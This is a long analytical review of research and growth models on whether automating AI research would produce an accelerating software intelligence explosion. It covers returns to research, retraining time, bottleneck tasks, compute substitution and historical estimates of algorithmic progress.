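Retraining can slow progress because pretraining takes weeks or months. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson of Forethought, simulates a period of rapid, accelerating progress. The period took about three times as long with retraining as without it if the first training run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30 days. Developers can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs instead of improving models. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*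 (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden model this tradeoff. If the pace of progress would otherwise double after every five doublings of software efficiency, it now doubles after every six, because one doubling is used to halve the training time. This lets the acceleration continue for a while, but there is still a minimum training time.

Extra chips cannot avoid the delay either. Burtsev shows that a small improvement can grow in each development cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number, however much research a developer does. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the improvement's effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year.

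Some of the delay comes from research itself. In the Jones model, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even if there are already billions of them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers worked on a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Training runs also contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work.

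Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a project can use at once. This limit rises as people and AI systems develop better ways to divide and coordinate the work. If it rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

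This would weaken a common inference from historical data. Trammell thinks that past research was usually short of researchers, not of ways to coordinate them, so even a reliable estimate of r above 1 would not show what happens when there are extremely many AI researchers. They may start with a large advantage, because new copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. To find out how far this advantage extends, Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period and seeing when the extra agents begin to duplicate work.

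Because so much depends on generation times, Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report them, especially for pretraining and RLVR. Unlike benchmark scores, those figures would show whether the loop was getting shorter.

### Acceleration in a narrow set of abilities

Self-improvement could also continue at full speed while most abilities lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues derive a separate condition for acceleration in broad capability, the kind that produces economic value. The combined strength of the loops, plus the rate at which the link between efficiency and broad capability changes (negative if the link is weakening), must exceed 1. For example, the loops with r = 1.2 have a combined strength of 1.1, so efficiency accelerates. If every 1% gain in efficiency also weakened the link by 0.2%, the total for broad capability would be 0.9, so its growth would slow down.

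Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives reasons to expect something like this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people make it their target. According to Reed, AI systems shut inside a data centre would get better at their own tests without becoming much better at most tasks outside it.

Reed points out that language models can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe, and infers that they become good at what they get to practise. Mechanize, a company that makes training environments, says an engineer spends a week building each one to correct one observed failure. If models gain skills one at a time like this, automating AI research would not by itself give them the other skills.

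Reed argues that companies do not have the data a model would need to practice most jobs. Programming is an exception because the code on the internet is the work itself. For closing an investment round or negotiating with an armed group, the internet mostly has descriptions and advice. Training on these is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. More efficient learning would not help without relevant data.

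Reed also doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because systems that cannot observe real success have no reliable way to tell whether they are learning the right thing from their simulations. Even in programming, according to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects. In markets, the necessary information, such as how customers will respond to a new product, may not exist until people make choices.

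Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow system could discover a much more efficient way to learn. It could then start a job without the right data and learn from experience, as a person does. Reed replies that researchers could not choose between such learning methods without a varied set of real problems to test them on. That seems too strong, because mathematics, programming and games already provide many different problems for comparing learning methods, although a method that does best on these might still do badly at negotiation.

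Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* disputes that faster progress needs more data. It defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less computing power and less data. Forethought concedes that progress depends on better data, and that beyond human level AI would have to make this data itself because there are no human examples to draw on. It expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality.

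Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed. Reed claims that superintelligence will require widespread use of AI in the economy, not that it is impossible, and companies can release their models while also automating their research. One reader of the essay made a similar reply, predicting that companies would start with the industries where deployment is easy and that the models' ability to generalise would grow from there. But feedback from the outside world can be slow. A program can test new code in seconds, whereas it can take years to learn whether a business strategy worked. If broad ability depends on such feedback, shorter training runs will do little to speed up its growth, and narrow abilities could improve much faster than broad ones.

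### How far away the physical limits are

If none of these obstacles stopped the loop first, software would eventually approach a limit on what a given amount of computing power can do. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI first fully automates AI research, this limit will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, which is a factor of between a million and 10 quadrillion.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and they assume that training the first AI able to automate the research will take about 10²⁸. The gap is four orders of magnitude, which they widen to between two and six to allow for uncertainty. For the second part of the estimate, they ask how much more efficient learning could be than it is in people.

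| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100 |
| Combining and extending the best human variations | 3 to 10 |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Faster communication than language allows | 3 to 10 |

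The product of these factors is between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because some gains may overlap and then add the gap of 2 to 6.

Most of these numbers are guesses, as Davidson and Houlden say. For the largest factor, they assume that the brain follows a rule derived from language models, under which a network should train on about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable weight. The brain has around 10¹⁴ connections but, by their rough count, takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, so the rule implies that it is badly undertrained. Nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains. The projected gains are also far larger than any on record. The largest that they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training GPT-2.

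Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, but it takes its estimate of gains beyond human learning from Davidson and Houlden, so it is not independent support. For hardware, it estimates that chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient within the present paradigm, and perhaps a few million times more efficient before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using solar energy captured on Earth. Software, chip efficiency and chip production together allow about 23 orders of magnitude of improvement, and solar power in space would allow more.

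A self-improvement loop could stop long before reaching these limits. Ord lists several lower ones, including those set by neural networks, silicon chips, and gaps in the available training data. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels of capability, and neither would have to produce anything close to a perfect reasoner.

The acceleration would also end well before the ceiling if returns declined as efficiency rose. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. They define r for research labour alone, with computing power for experiments held fixed. At their central estimates, r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away. On these figures, r falls to 1 once efficiency has risen roughly 70-fold, a sixth of the way to the limit in orders of magnitude, and progress then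 starts to slow. By that point full automation has already made software progress about eight times faster, and feedback has added at most about a third to that pace.

Across the whole range of their assumptions, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into one. They caution that returns might fall much sooner than they assume, perhaps because further gains require experiments too large for the available chips. Returns might also hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, in which case a loop starting at r = 1.2 would keep accelerating for about ten orders of magnitude instead of two.

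## Formal arguments on whether full automation is needed

Most of the growth models discussed so far assume that AI systems already do all the research. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, the step L = C·A assumes there is only AI labour. Such a model can test whether full automation is sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration, but testing whether it is necessary requires a model that also includes human labour.

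### Why full automation is not sufficient

In the loop with r = 0.8, AI does all the research, but the growth rate still falls by about 10% each time efficiency doubles. This possibility is one reason Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good's premise is that each machine can design a better one. That is also true if the gains keep shrinking and capability approaches a ceiling. His argument needs a further premise about how large the improvements are and how quickly they come, which he did not supply.

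Full automation could still bring a very large one-time gain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands. On Davidson and Houlden's central estimates, full automation would make software progress eight times faster. In a loop with r = 0.8, efficiency would then have to double 20 times, a millionfold gain, before progress slowed to its pre-automation rate.

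### Keeping people in the loop

Now let a fixed number of human researchers, H, work alongside the AI systems, and let total research effort be

L = H^(1−s) · (C·A)^s

The exponent s is the AI share of research effort, the percentage rise in total effort when AI labour rises by 1%. If s is 0.6, doubling the AI labour raises research effort by 52%. Putting this into Jones's equation and dividing by A gives

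growth rate of A = δ H^(λ(1−s)) C^(λs) A^(λs−β)

Rising efficiency still enlarges the AI workforce, but only part of the research effort now grows with it, so the benefit has strength λs instead of λ. The difficulty of finding ideas is unchanged at β. The growth rate therefore rises with A exactly when λs is greater than β, or equivalently when

s·r > 1

With r = 1.2, an AI share s above 0.83 is enough, and with r = 2, a share above 0.5 is enough. If r is below 1, no share is enough, because s cannot exceed 1. The number of people does not appear in the condition, so a company that dismissed half its researchers would slow down but stay on the same side of the threshold.

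Full automation is therefore not necessary in this model. The result is a special case of the three-term condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive, with s standing for the combined effect of the last two terms.

The amount of work that AI does is a poor guide to s. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but more AI labour might add little if coding was not what limited research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI's share of research spending instead. If a company divides its research budget as efficiently as possible, the effect of each input on research effort equals that input's share of spending. An s of 0.83 would then mean that five of every six research dollars went on running AI researchers and the sixth on everything else, including experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on this spending.

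The equation also makes the strong assumption that s is constant. With s = 0.6, doubling AI labour raises research effort by 52% whether each person works with ten AI researchers or ten billion. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is exactly one, so AI labour can always make up for a shortage of people. If people and AI are poorer substitutes than that, s does not stay constant.

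### Bottleneck tasks

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work.

| Speed of AI on its part, compared with people | Time for the whole project | Overall speed-up | AI share s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 100 days | 1 | 0.90 |
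| 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 | 0.47 |
| 100 times | 10.9 days | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 times | 10.1 days | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| Unlimited | 10 days | 10 | 0 |

The project never runs more than ten times as fast, however fast the AI becomes, because people still need ten days for their part. The last column shows the AI's share of the remaining time. That share equals s if doubling the AI labour halves the time the AI's part takes.

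With r = 1.2, this loop starts just above the threshold, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. It drops below the threshold once AI works 1.8 times as fast as people, which cuts the whole project from 100 days to 60. With r = 2, the acceleration lasts until AI is nine times as fast. In both cases the acceleration ends because AI's tasks take up less of the project's time as AI gets faster.

Economists call this the Baumol effect. Tadepalli (2026) says in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this is why Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive economic growth. They describe production as a large set of tasks, where rapid progress on most tasks cannot sustain growth if a few essential ones lag behind.

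Tadepalli applies their framework to AI research and derives a more general limit. If AI labour were unlimited but people still had to do some of the tasks, research could speed up at most by a factor of

(1 / human-only share of tasks)^(1 / (1 − elasticity of substitution))

At an elasticity of zero, extra work on one task can never make up for too little work on another, and the formula gives the same limits as Amdahl's law. Higher elasticities give much higher limits.

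| Tasks that AI can do | Limit with elasticity 0 | Limit with elasticity 0.5 | Limit with elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | about 130,000 times |

Part of the gain comes from people moving from the tasks that AI has taken over to the remaining ones. If AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The rest of the gain comes from substitution. For example, a team with few people to analyse results might run so many more experiments that the answer becomes obvious.

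The familiar tenfold limit is therefore the most pessimistic case. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, from a model by the research group Epoch AI, but published estimates of how easily computing power can replace research labour range from not at all to very easily. For any elasticity below one, the limit is finite, and a loop that reaches it returns to the pace of its human staff.

### Automation that never finishes

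A finite limit doesn't have to stop the loop if the limit keeps rising. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the tasks, but their share shrinks as AI improves. Acceleration can then sustain itself forever without full automation, provided two conditions hold.

If we measure A so that 1% more efficiency means 1% more AI labour, the first condition is simply r > 1. The second is

r·μ > 1 − elasticity of substitution

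where μ (mu) is the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks when efficiency rises by 1%. With r = 1.2 and an elasticity of 0.61, μ has to exceed about 0.33, which means that every doubling of efficiency must hand at least a fifth of the remaining human tasks to AI. With an elasticity of zero, it must hand over at least 44% of them.

Rapid gains in AI efficiency cannot compensate for slow automation of new tasks, because the tasks still done by humans limit overall progress. Nor can rapid automation compensate if efficiency barely improves, because the company then spreads the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

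The condition s·r > 1 omits this second channel because it treats the division of work as fixed. If AI takes over tasks fast enough, s rises towards one and the condition becomes r > 1. Full automation is therefore not strictly necessary here either, but the share of work that only humans can do has to keep falling towards zero. A company that automated 90% of its research and then stopped automating would get a large speed-up, followed by a slowdown.

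To find out whether AI is taking over tasks fast enough, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to extra computing power. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test, Tadepalli estimates that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work with each doubling.

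On these figures, AI is taking over tasks more than three times as fast as the second condition requires, while efficiency is improving at only 1.07 times the required pace. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion.

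If this is right, the tasks that AI cannot yet do are a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of finding new ideas. But the calculation assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length. Choosing which of ten experiments to run may take a senior researcher ten minutes, so under this assumption AI would have mastered that task long ago. Chan and colleagues also think that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, but they concede that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard or how tightly they would constrain progress.

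### The argument from evolution

In the models above, AI does the same tasks as human researchers. Nesov questions this assumption with an argument from evolution. Natural selection has no mind, yet its loop of variation and selection produced human intelligence. A loop can therefore reach and surpass human level even if nothing in it starts at that level. It remains an open question whether such a loop could run fast enough on existing computers.

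Nesov thinks language models might provide the speed once agents handle routine research, because the models could then use their improved reasoning to set tasks for the next round of RLVR. The first models would not need to invent new concepts, as long as many rounds of training eventually produced models that could. Such a loop might involve no people and still fall short of full automation, because its AI could not at first do everything a human researcher can.

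One objection is that human level might be a real threshold, because chimpanzees are useless for improving on evolution while humans, their close relatives, are extremely good at it. But language models already do things no chimpanzee can, such as solving olympiad mathematics problems, and a person who grew up outside any culture would not build a computer either. So we can't tell from this comparison which side of the threshold current models are on.

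The argument from evolution shows that a loop can work without a human-level researcher, but it gives little reason to expect a fast one. Evolution had billions of years, populations of organisms to experiment on, and an evaluator, survival, that could not be gamed. A developer has a limited number of chips and much less reliable evaluators. Agents that handle routine work might also quickly use up the improvements that are easy to find with present chips, and then have to wait for more computing power, as human researchers would.

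### Fast, cheap junior labour

A more practical proposal is to automate only the work of research engineers. Suppose AI agents could write the code for experiments, run and monitor the experiments, and fix whatever broke. They would have no special insight, but they would cost little, never stop working and run perhaps ten times as fast as a person. Some AI researchers think this alone could speed up the labour side of research as much as making every employee work ten times faster.

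Sceptics answer that AI companies can afford to hire as many competent engineers as they want, and would already have done so if engineering were holding them back. They think research is limited by chips and by the few senior people who decide which ideas get a large training run. Ideas that work in a small model often fail in a big one, and a wrong choice can waste millions of dollars, so running ten times as many small experiments would not bring ten times the progress. The agents would also use chips that could have run experiments. Sceptics therefore think the speed-up might be twofold at most.

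The point about hiring is weaker than it looks. No company can hire an engineer who thinks ten times as fast as other engineers, and adding more people at normal speed does not help when each step depends on the one before. Good engineers also make experiments need less compute, which frees chips. The agents do not have to be expensive either. Fifty of them, each producing 70 tokens (fragments of text) a second for a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year at $15 per million tokens.

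The sceptics' claim about ideas is harder to answer. Tadepalli notes that Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks partly to avoid it. Within each task, though, quantity can still replace quality in the model. That is reasonable where a good evaluator can pick the best of a thousand mediocre attempts, as with kernels, but much less reasonable where judging the attempts is the difficult part.

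Amdahl's law helps show that the disagreement is about how much of the work AI can speed up. A twofold limit means that half the work cannot go any faster, while a tenfold speed-up requires AI to accelerate at least 90% of it. Both figures describe a one-time gain, and the acceleration would sustain itself only if the agents later took over more senior work too.

### Many tools and many laboratories

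A loop might also work without any single system that resembles a researcher. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler describes AI progress as the work of many specialised tools, with people connecting them. Deep learning practitioners once worked out by hand the formulas for adjusting a network's weights. Software such as Theano automated this laborious work and opened the field to far more people. Other tools now look for better network designs or find good training settings, the latter often with about a tenth of the resources that a simple search needs. Drexler argues that AI can also learn to coordinate the tools, so no individual tool has to be general.

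Drexler adds that removing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while removing all of them would be revolutionary. This is Amdahl's law again, and it limits what we can conclude from the example, because a collection of narrow tools that together removed every bottleneck would come close to full automation, even if no single tool could do a researcher's job.

Burtsev shows that two laboratories can be above the threshold together even if each is below it alone. Suppose each has a reproduction number of 0.7. If they work alone, the effect of an improvement fades to 17% of its original size after five development cycles. Now suppose that each also gains 0.4 units for every unit of improvement at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. If both start with one unit, each has 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units after the next cycle and 1.6 after five.

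For larger networks, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix and takes its dominant eigenvalue, which is the reproduction number of the whole network. In one invented scenario, competing blocs that are each below the threshold have a joint reproduction number of about 1.15. In another, laboratories that share a great deal take 2.8 years to go from the first capability milestone to the second. Closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though Burtsev gives them more research effort and shorter development cycles.

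The result depends on each laboratory learning things from its rivals that it would not have found by itself. Rivals add little to each other's progress if they pursue the same ideas or keep their discoveries secret. Still, the result means that the level of automation at any one company is not enough to determine whether the loop sustains itself. Rivals' discoveries are an outside input to any one laboratory, so a test that holds outside inputs fixed has to cover the whole field.

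### Research judgement

Deciding what is worth trying may be impossible to leave out of any of these schemes. Cunningham and colleagues give a lack of "taste" in AI agents as an example of how human labour could become the bottleneck. Judgement affects the value of all the other work, since a thousand agents carrying out a bad idea achieve very little. The demand for it also grows with the number of experiments. If each decision takes ten minutes, a team can easily make five a day, but 5,000 a day from AI agents would hold it up.

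Suppose judgement is 5% of the work and people continue to do it. Under Amdahl's law, research can speed up at most twentyfold. Near that limit, more AI labour adds almost nothing, and progress again depends on a fixed human staff, so it slows as ideas get harder to find.

Trying many ideas can partly replace choosing well. This works when experiments are small, but no company has the chips to test a thousand ideas at full scale. AI might also acquire good judgement, which researchers can test by comparing its choices with people's. Some sceptics expect that any AI able to pick the best ideas could do all the other intellectual work too. Judgement would then be the last task to be automated, and there would be no lasting period before full automation in which partial automation kept the loop accelerating.

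Judgement could also speed up research instead of holding it back, if AI came to choose research directions better than the best human researchers. Tadepalli's model counts this only as an efficiency gain on the task of choosing directions. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, which other forecasts treat as important.

Whether full automation is needed thus depends mainly on whether the human-only share of research keeps shrinking or levels off. If it levels off, even at 0.1%, and AI cannot easily substitute for the remaining human work, the acceleration must eventually end, and only full automation would remove the limit. But under Amdahl's law, a 0.1% share would still let research become up to a thousand times faster before then.

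All four combinations of automation and acceleration are possible in the simple model with a constant AI share. The table gives an example of each, all with λ = 0.6. The percentages are the change in the growth rate each time efficiency doubles.

| | Acceleration sustains itself | Acceleration does not sustain itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Full automation (s = 1)** | r = 1.2, so s·r = 1.2 and the growth rate rises by 7% | r = 0.8, so s·r = 0.8 and the growth rate falls by 10% |
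| **Partial automation** | r = 2 and s = 0.6, so s·r = 1.2 and the growth rate rises by 4% | r = 1.2 and s = 0.5, so s·r = 0.6 and the growth rate falls by 13% |

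## Historical data on research returns and computing power

All four examples in that table use assumed values of r. Researchers have tried to estimate the real value from past progress in software, and to find out whether AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. If it could not, even full automation might not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

### Estimating the returns to research

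The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows by 30% a year and effort by 20%, r is roughly 1.5. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and recommends it only for rough estimates, because it works best when efficiency and effort have both settled into steady exponential growth. If a field has had the same number of researchers for ten years, its software still improves in Jones's model, so dividing by zero growth in effort gives an infinite r, whatever the true value.

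Erdil and colleagues' best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured efficiency by how much less computing power newer versions needed to play as well as older ones, and effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's testing platform. Between 2013 and 2024 efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4. They then used a better method, fitting a version of Jones's equation that allows for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. With 255 data points, they could use the ups and downs in testing to estimate how strongly progress responded to effort. This gave an r of 0.83, slightly below the threshold of 1, but the standard error of 0.15 is large enough that the true value could still be 1.

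For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by counting the authors who had published on each topic. One observation is too little to fit the equation directly, so they started with a wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 38, and used the observed rate to narrow it.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of r | 90% range |
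|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of practice needed) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a logical formula can be true) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of mathematical optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

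All four medians are above 1, but three of the ranges extend below it. The ranges understate the uncertainty because they depend on the assumptions that Jones's equation holds and that author counts measure effort well.

### Why the estimates are fragile

SAT solvers are the only field whose whole estimated range is above 1, but the evidence for that estimate is weak. Erdil and colleagues relied on a remark in another paper that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. They combined this with Moore's law, under which hardware efficiency doubles about every two years.

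Counting authors is also a crude way to measure effort. The number of people working on the leading chess programs, for example, can grow much faster than the number studying game-playing programs in general, and the faster effort appears to grow, the lower the estimate of r. A count can also miss contributions from other fields. Language models use residual connections, a feature of network design that owes much to computer vision research, but a count of language researchers would leave out the people who did that work. Researchers may also move into a field because it is already advancing quickly, so that progress partly causes the growth in effort.

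A longer record does not necessarily solve these problems. Erdil and colleagues also examined 66 years of US economic data and estimated that r was about 0.25. But the number of researchers and productivity had risen so closely together that the 66 observations provided only about as much information as three would for estimating λ and β separately. The data could not even rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity.

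Estimates based on author counts also leave out computing power, which grew at the same time as the number of researchers. Suppose efficiency doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice. If we count only researchers, r is 1.5. But if computing power for experiments doubled six times over the same period, and people and chips each account for half of research effort, then total effort doubled four times and r is only 0.75. If the supply of chips then stops growing, only the half of the effort that comes from people can still increase, and the figure to compare with the threshold falls to 0.375.

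The chess estimate has the opposite problem. Each test on Stockfish's platform uses computing power, so the result of 0.83 measures how progress responded to more experiments. We can infer little from it about what more researchers would have achieved with the same chips.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, builds on these estimates and gives the most weight to computer vision. It adds a rough r of 4 for algorithms in general, because their efficiency on large amounts of data typically grew by 28% a year while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. The report then raises its estimate because the vision data leave out improvements that developers add after the main training, such as better harnesses, and count only more efficient ways of doing the same thing, not new abilities.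 Adjusting for each of these omissions might double r. The report's best guess is an r of between 1 and 4.

That would not be unusual for computing. Davidson earlier estimated an r of about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though this may be somewhat too high. But all these figures come from a time when researchers' computing power grew every year. To allow for a fixed supply of chips, Forethought lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2. The adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes both loops that slow down and loops that accelerate.

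### Why experiments could hold back automated research

If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, it would have far more ideas than it could test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model already used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024. The final training of its models used the other 10%.

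After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of training language models grew about threefold a year, so r comes out just under 1. A newer calibration by Cunningham and colleagues also gives about 1.

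That is the return when people and chips increase together. If AI labour increases while the supply of chips stays fixed, the condition is again s·r > 1, where s is now the share of research effort that does not come from experiments. If s is one third, r would have to exceed 3.

This calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between labour and computing power. If the elasticity is lower, chips limit how fast research can go, just as human-only tasks do. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula gives a twofold limit if labour and chips are equally important at the start.

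### What companies' purchases reveal

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. They first worked out what an explosion would require if AI could fully replace human researchers while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Apart from the borderline case of an elasticity of exactly one, there are two conditions:

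- AI labour must be able to replace computing power easily, with an elasticity above one.
- The returns to research, r, must be above 1, as in the Jones model.

If the elasticity is below one, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. But then a fixed human staff could set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Their analysis therefore implies that full automation is not enough to start an explosion if AI labour is a poor substitute for experiments.

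To estimate the elasticity, they looked at how companies responded to changes in relative prices. Suppose wages stay the same while the price of computing power halves. If a company then uses twice as much computing power per employee, the elasticity is one. If it uses six times as much, the elasticity is about 2.6, because the company has shifted heavily towards the cheaper input. The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest combination of people and chips for the research they want to do.

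Whitfill and Wu applied the method to 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers and computing power can readily replace each other.

They then tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the best current models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more computing power. The estimated elasticity in this version was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grew.

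Both results arise because companies moved their spending from staff to computing power over the decade. The first version uses the price of computing power, which was becoming much cheaper relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper, which suggests that they could easily use it in place of people. The second version uses the price of an experiment at the frontier, which was rising faster than wages. That companies spent a growing share on experiments despite the rising price suggests that they could not do without them.

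Neither estimate is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. The ratio seems inconsistent with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power went to experiments, though the two figures may count different things. An error of the same size every year would not affect the results, but a change in the true ratio over time would.

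This assumption is especially damaging to the second version because it keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in the data. It also puts the same figures for training computing power on both sides of the regression, leaving little for prices to explain. The estimate near zero may therefore partly reflect how they built the data. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and some of their wage figures come from job advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

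Another historical argument against the bottleneck is that computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit on progress. If the elasticity of substitution between them were well below one, we would expect one of them to have become a limit. This is a good argument against a strict limit on raw computing power, but it is weaker if the scarce input is experiments near the frontier, because those experiments have grown in size along with the supply of chips.

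### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Growing computing power may also have made past algorithmic progress look faster than it was. By one influential estimate, the efficiency of training language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more computing power it then needed.

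Most individual changes saved less than half the computing power. All the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into fragments, and networks that use only some of their weights at a time raised the total to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is almost 300 times larger.

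Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the comparison with models of different sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a transformer, the design behind today's language models, to reach a modest level of performance. It needed 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. But most improvements made to transformers after 2017 saved about the same proportion of computing power at every size tested.

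These results imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold when extended to the scale of 2023 models. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger network and more training text, which also helps most at large scale, contributes another factor of 3.7. Together, they account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For models trained with only about 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved just 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware under Moore's law.

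An extreme model shows what this could mean for self-improvement. Let A again be algorithmic efficiency and T the computing power used for training, in units that make the two comparable, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers.

| Algorithms (A) | Training computing power (T) | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
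| 200 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 |

With T fixed at 100, capability rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A, until A reaches 100, after which better algorithms have no effect. The elasticity of capability to efficiency then drops from one to zero, so the core feedback loop has no strength, however high r is. Full automation would not help, since AI researchers would only add to a stock of algorithms too advanced for the available chips.

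The last row shows how we could misread history. When training computing power doubles from 100 to 200, capability quadruples, although nobody has discovered anything new. An observer who expected capability to rise in proportion to computing power would wrongly credit one of the two doublings in capability to better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with real designs. If developers train the same kind of transformer with more computing power each year, its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but does not grow relative to a simpler transformer.

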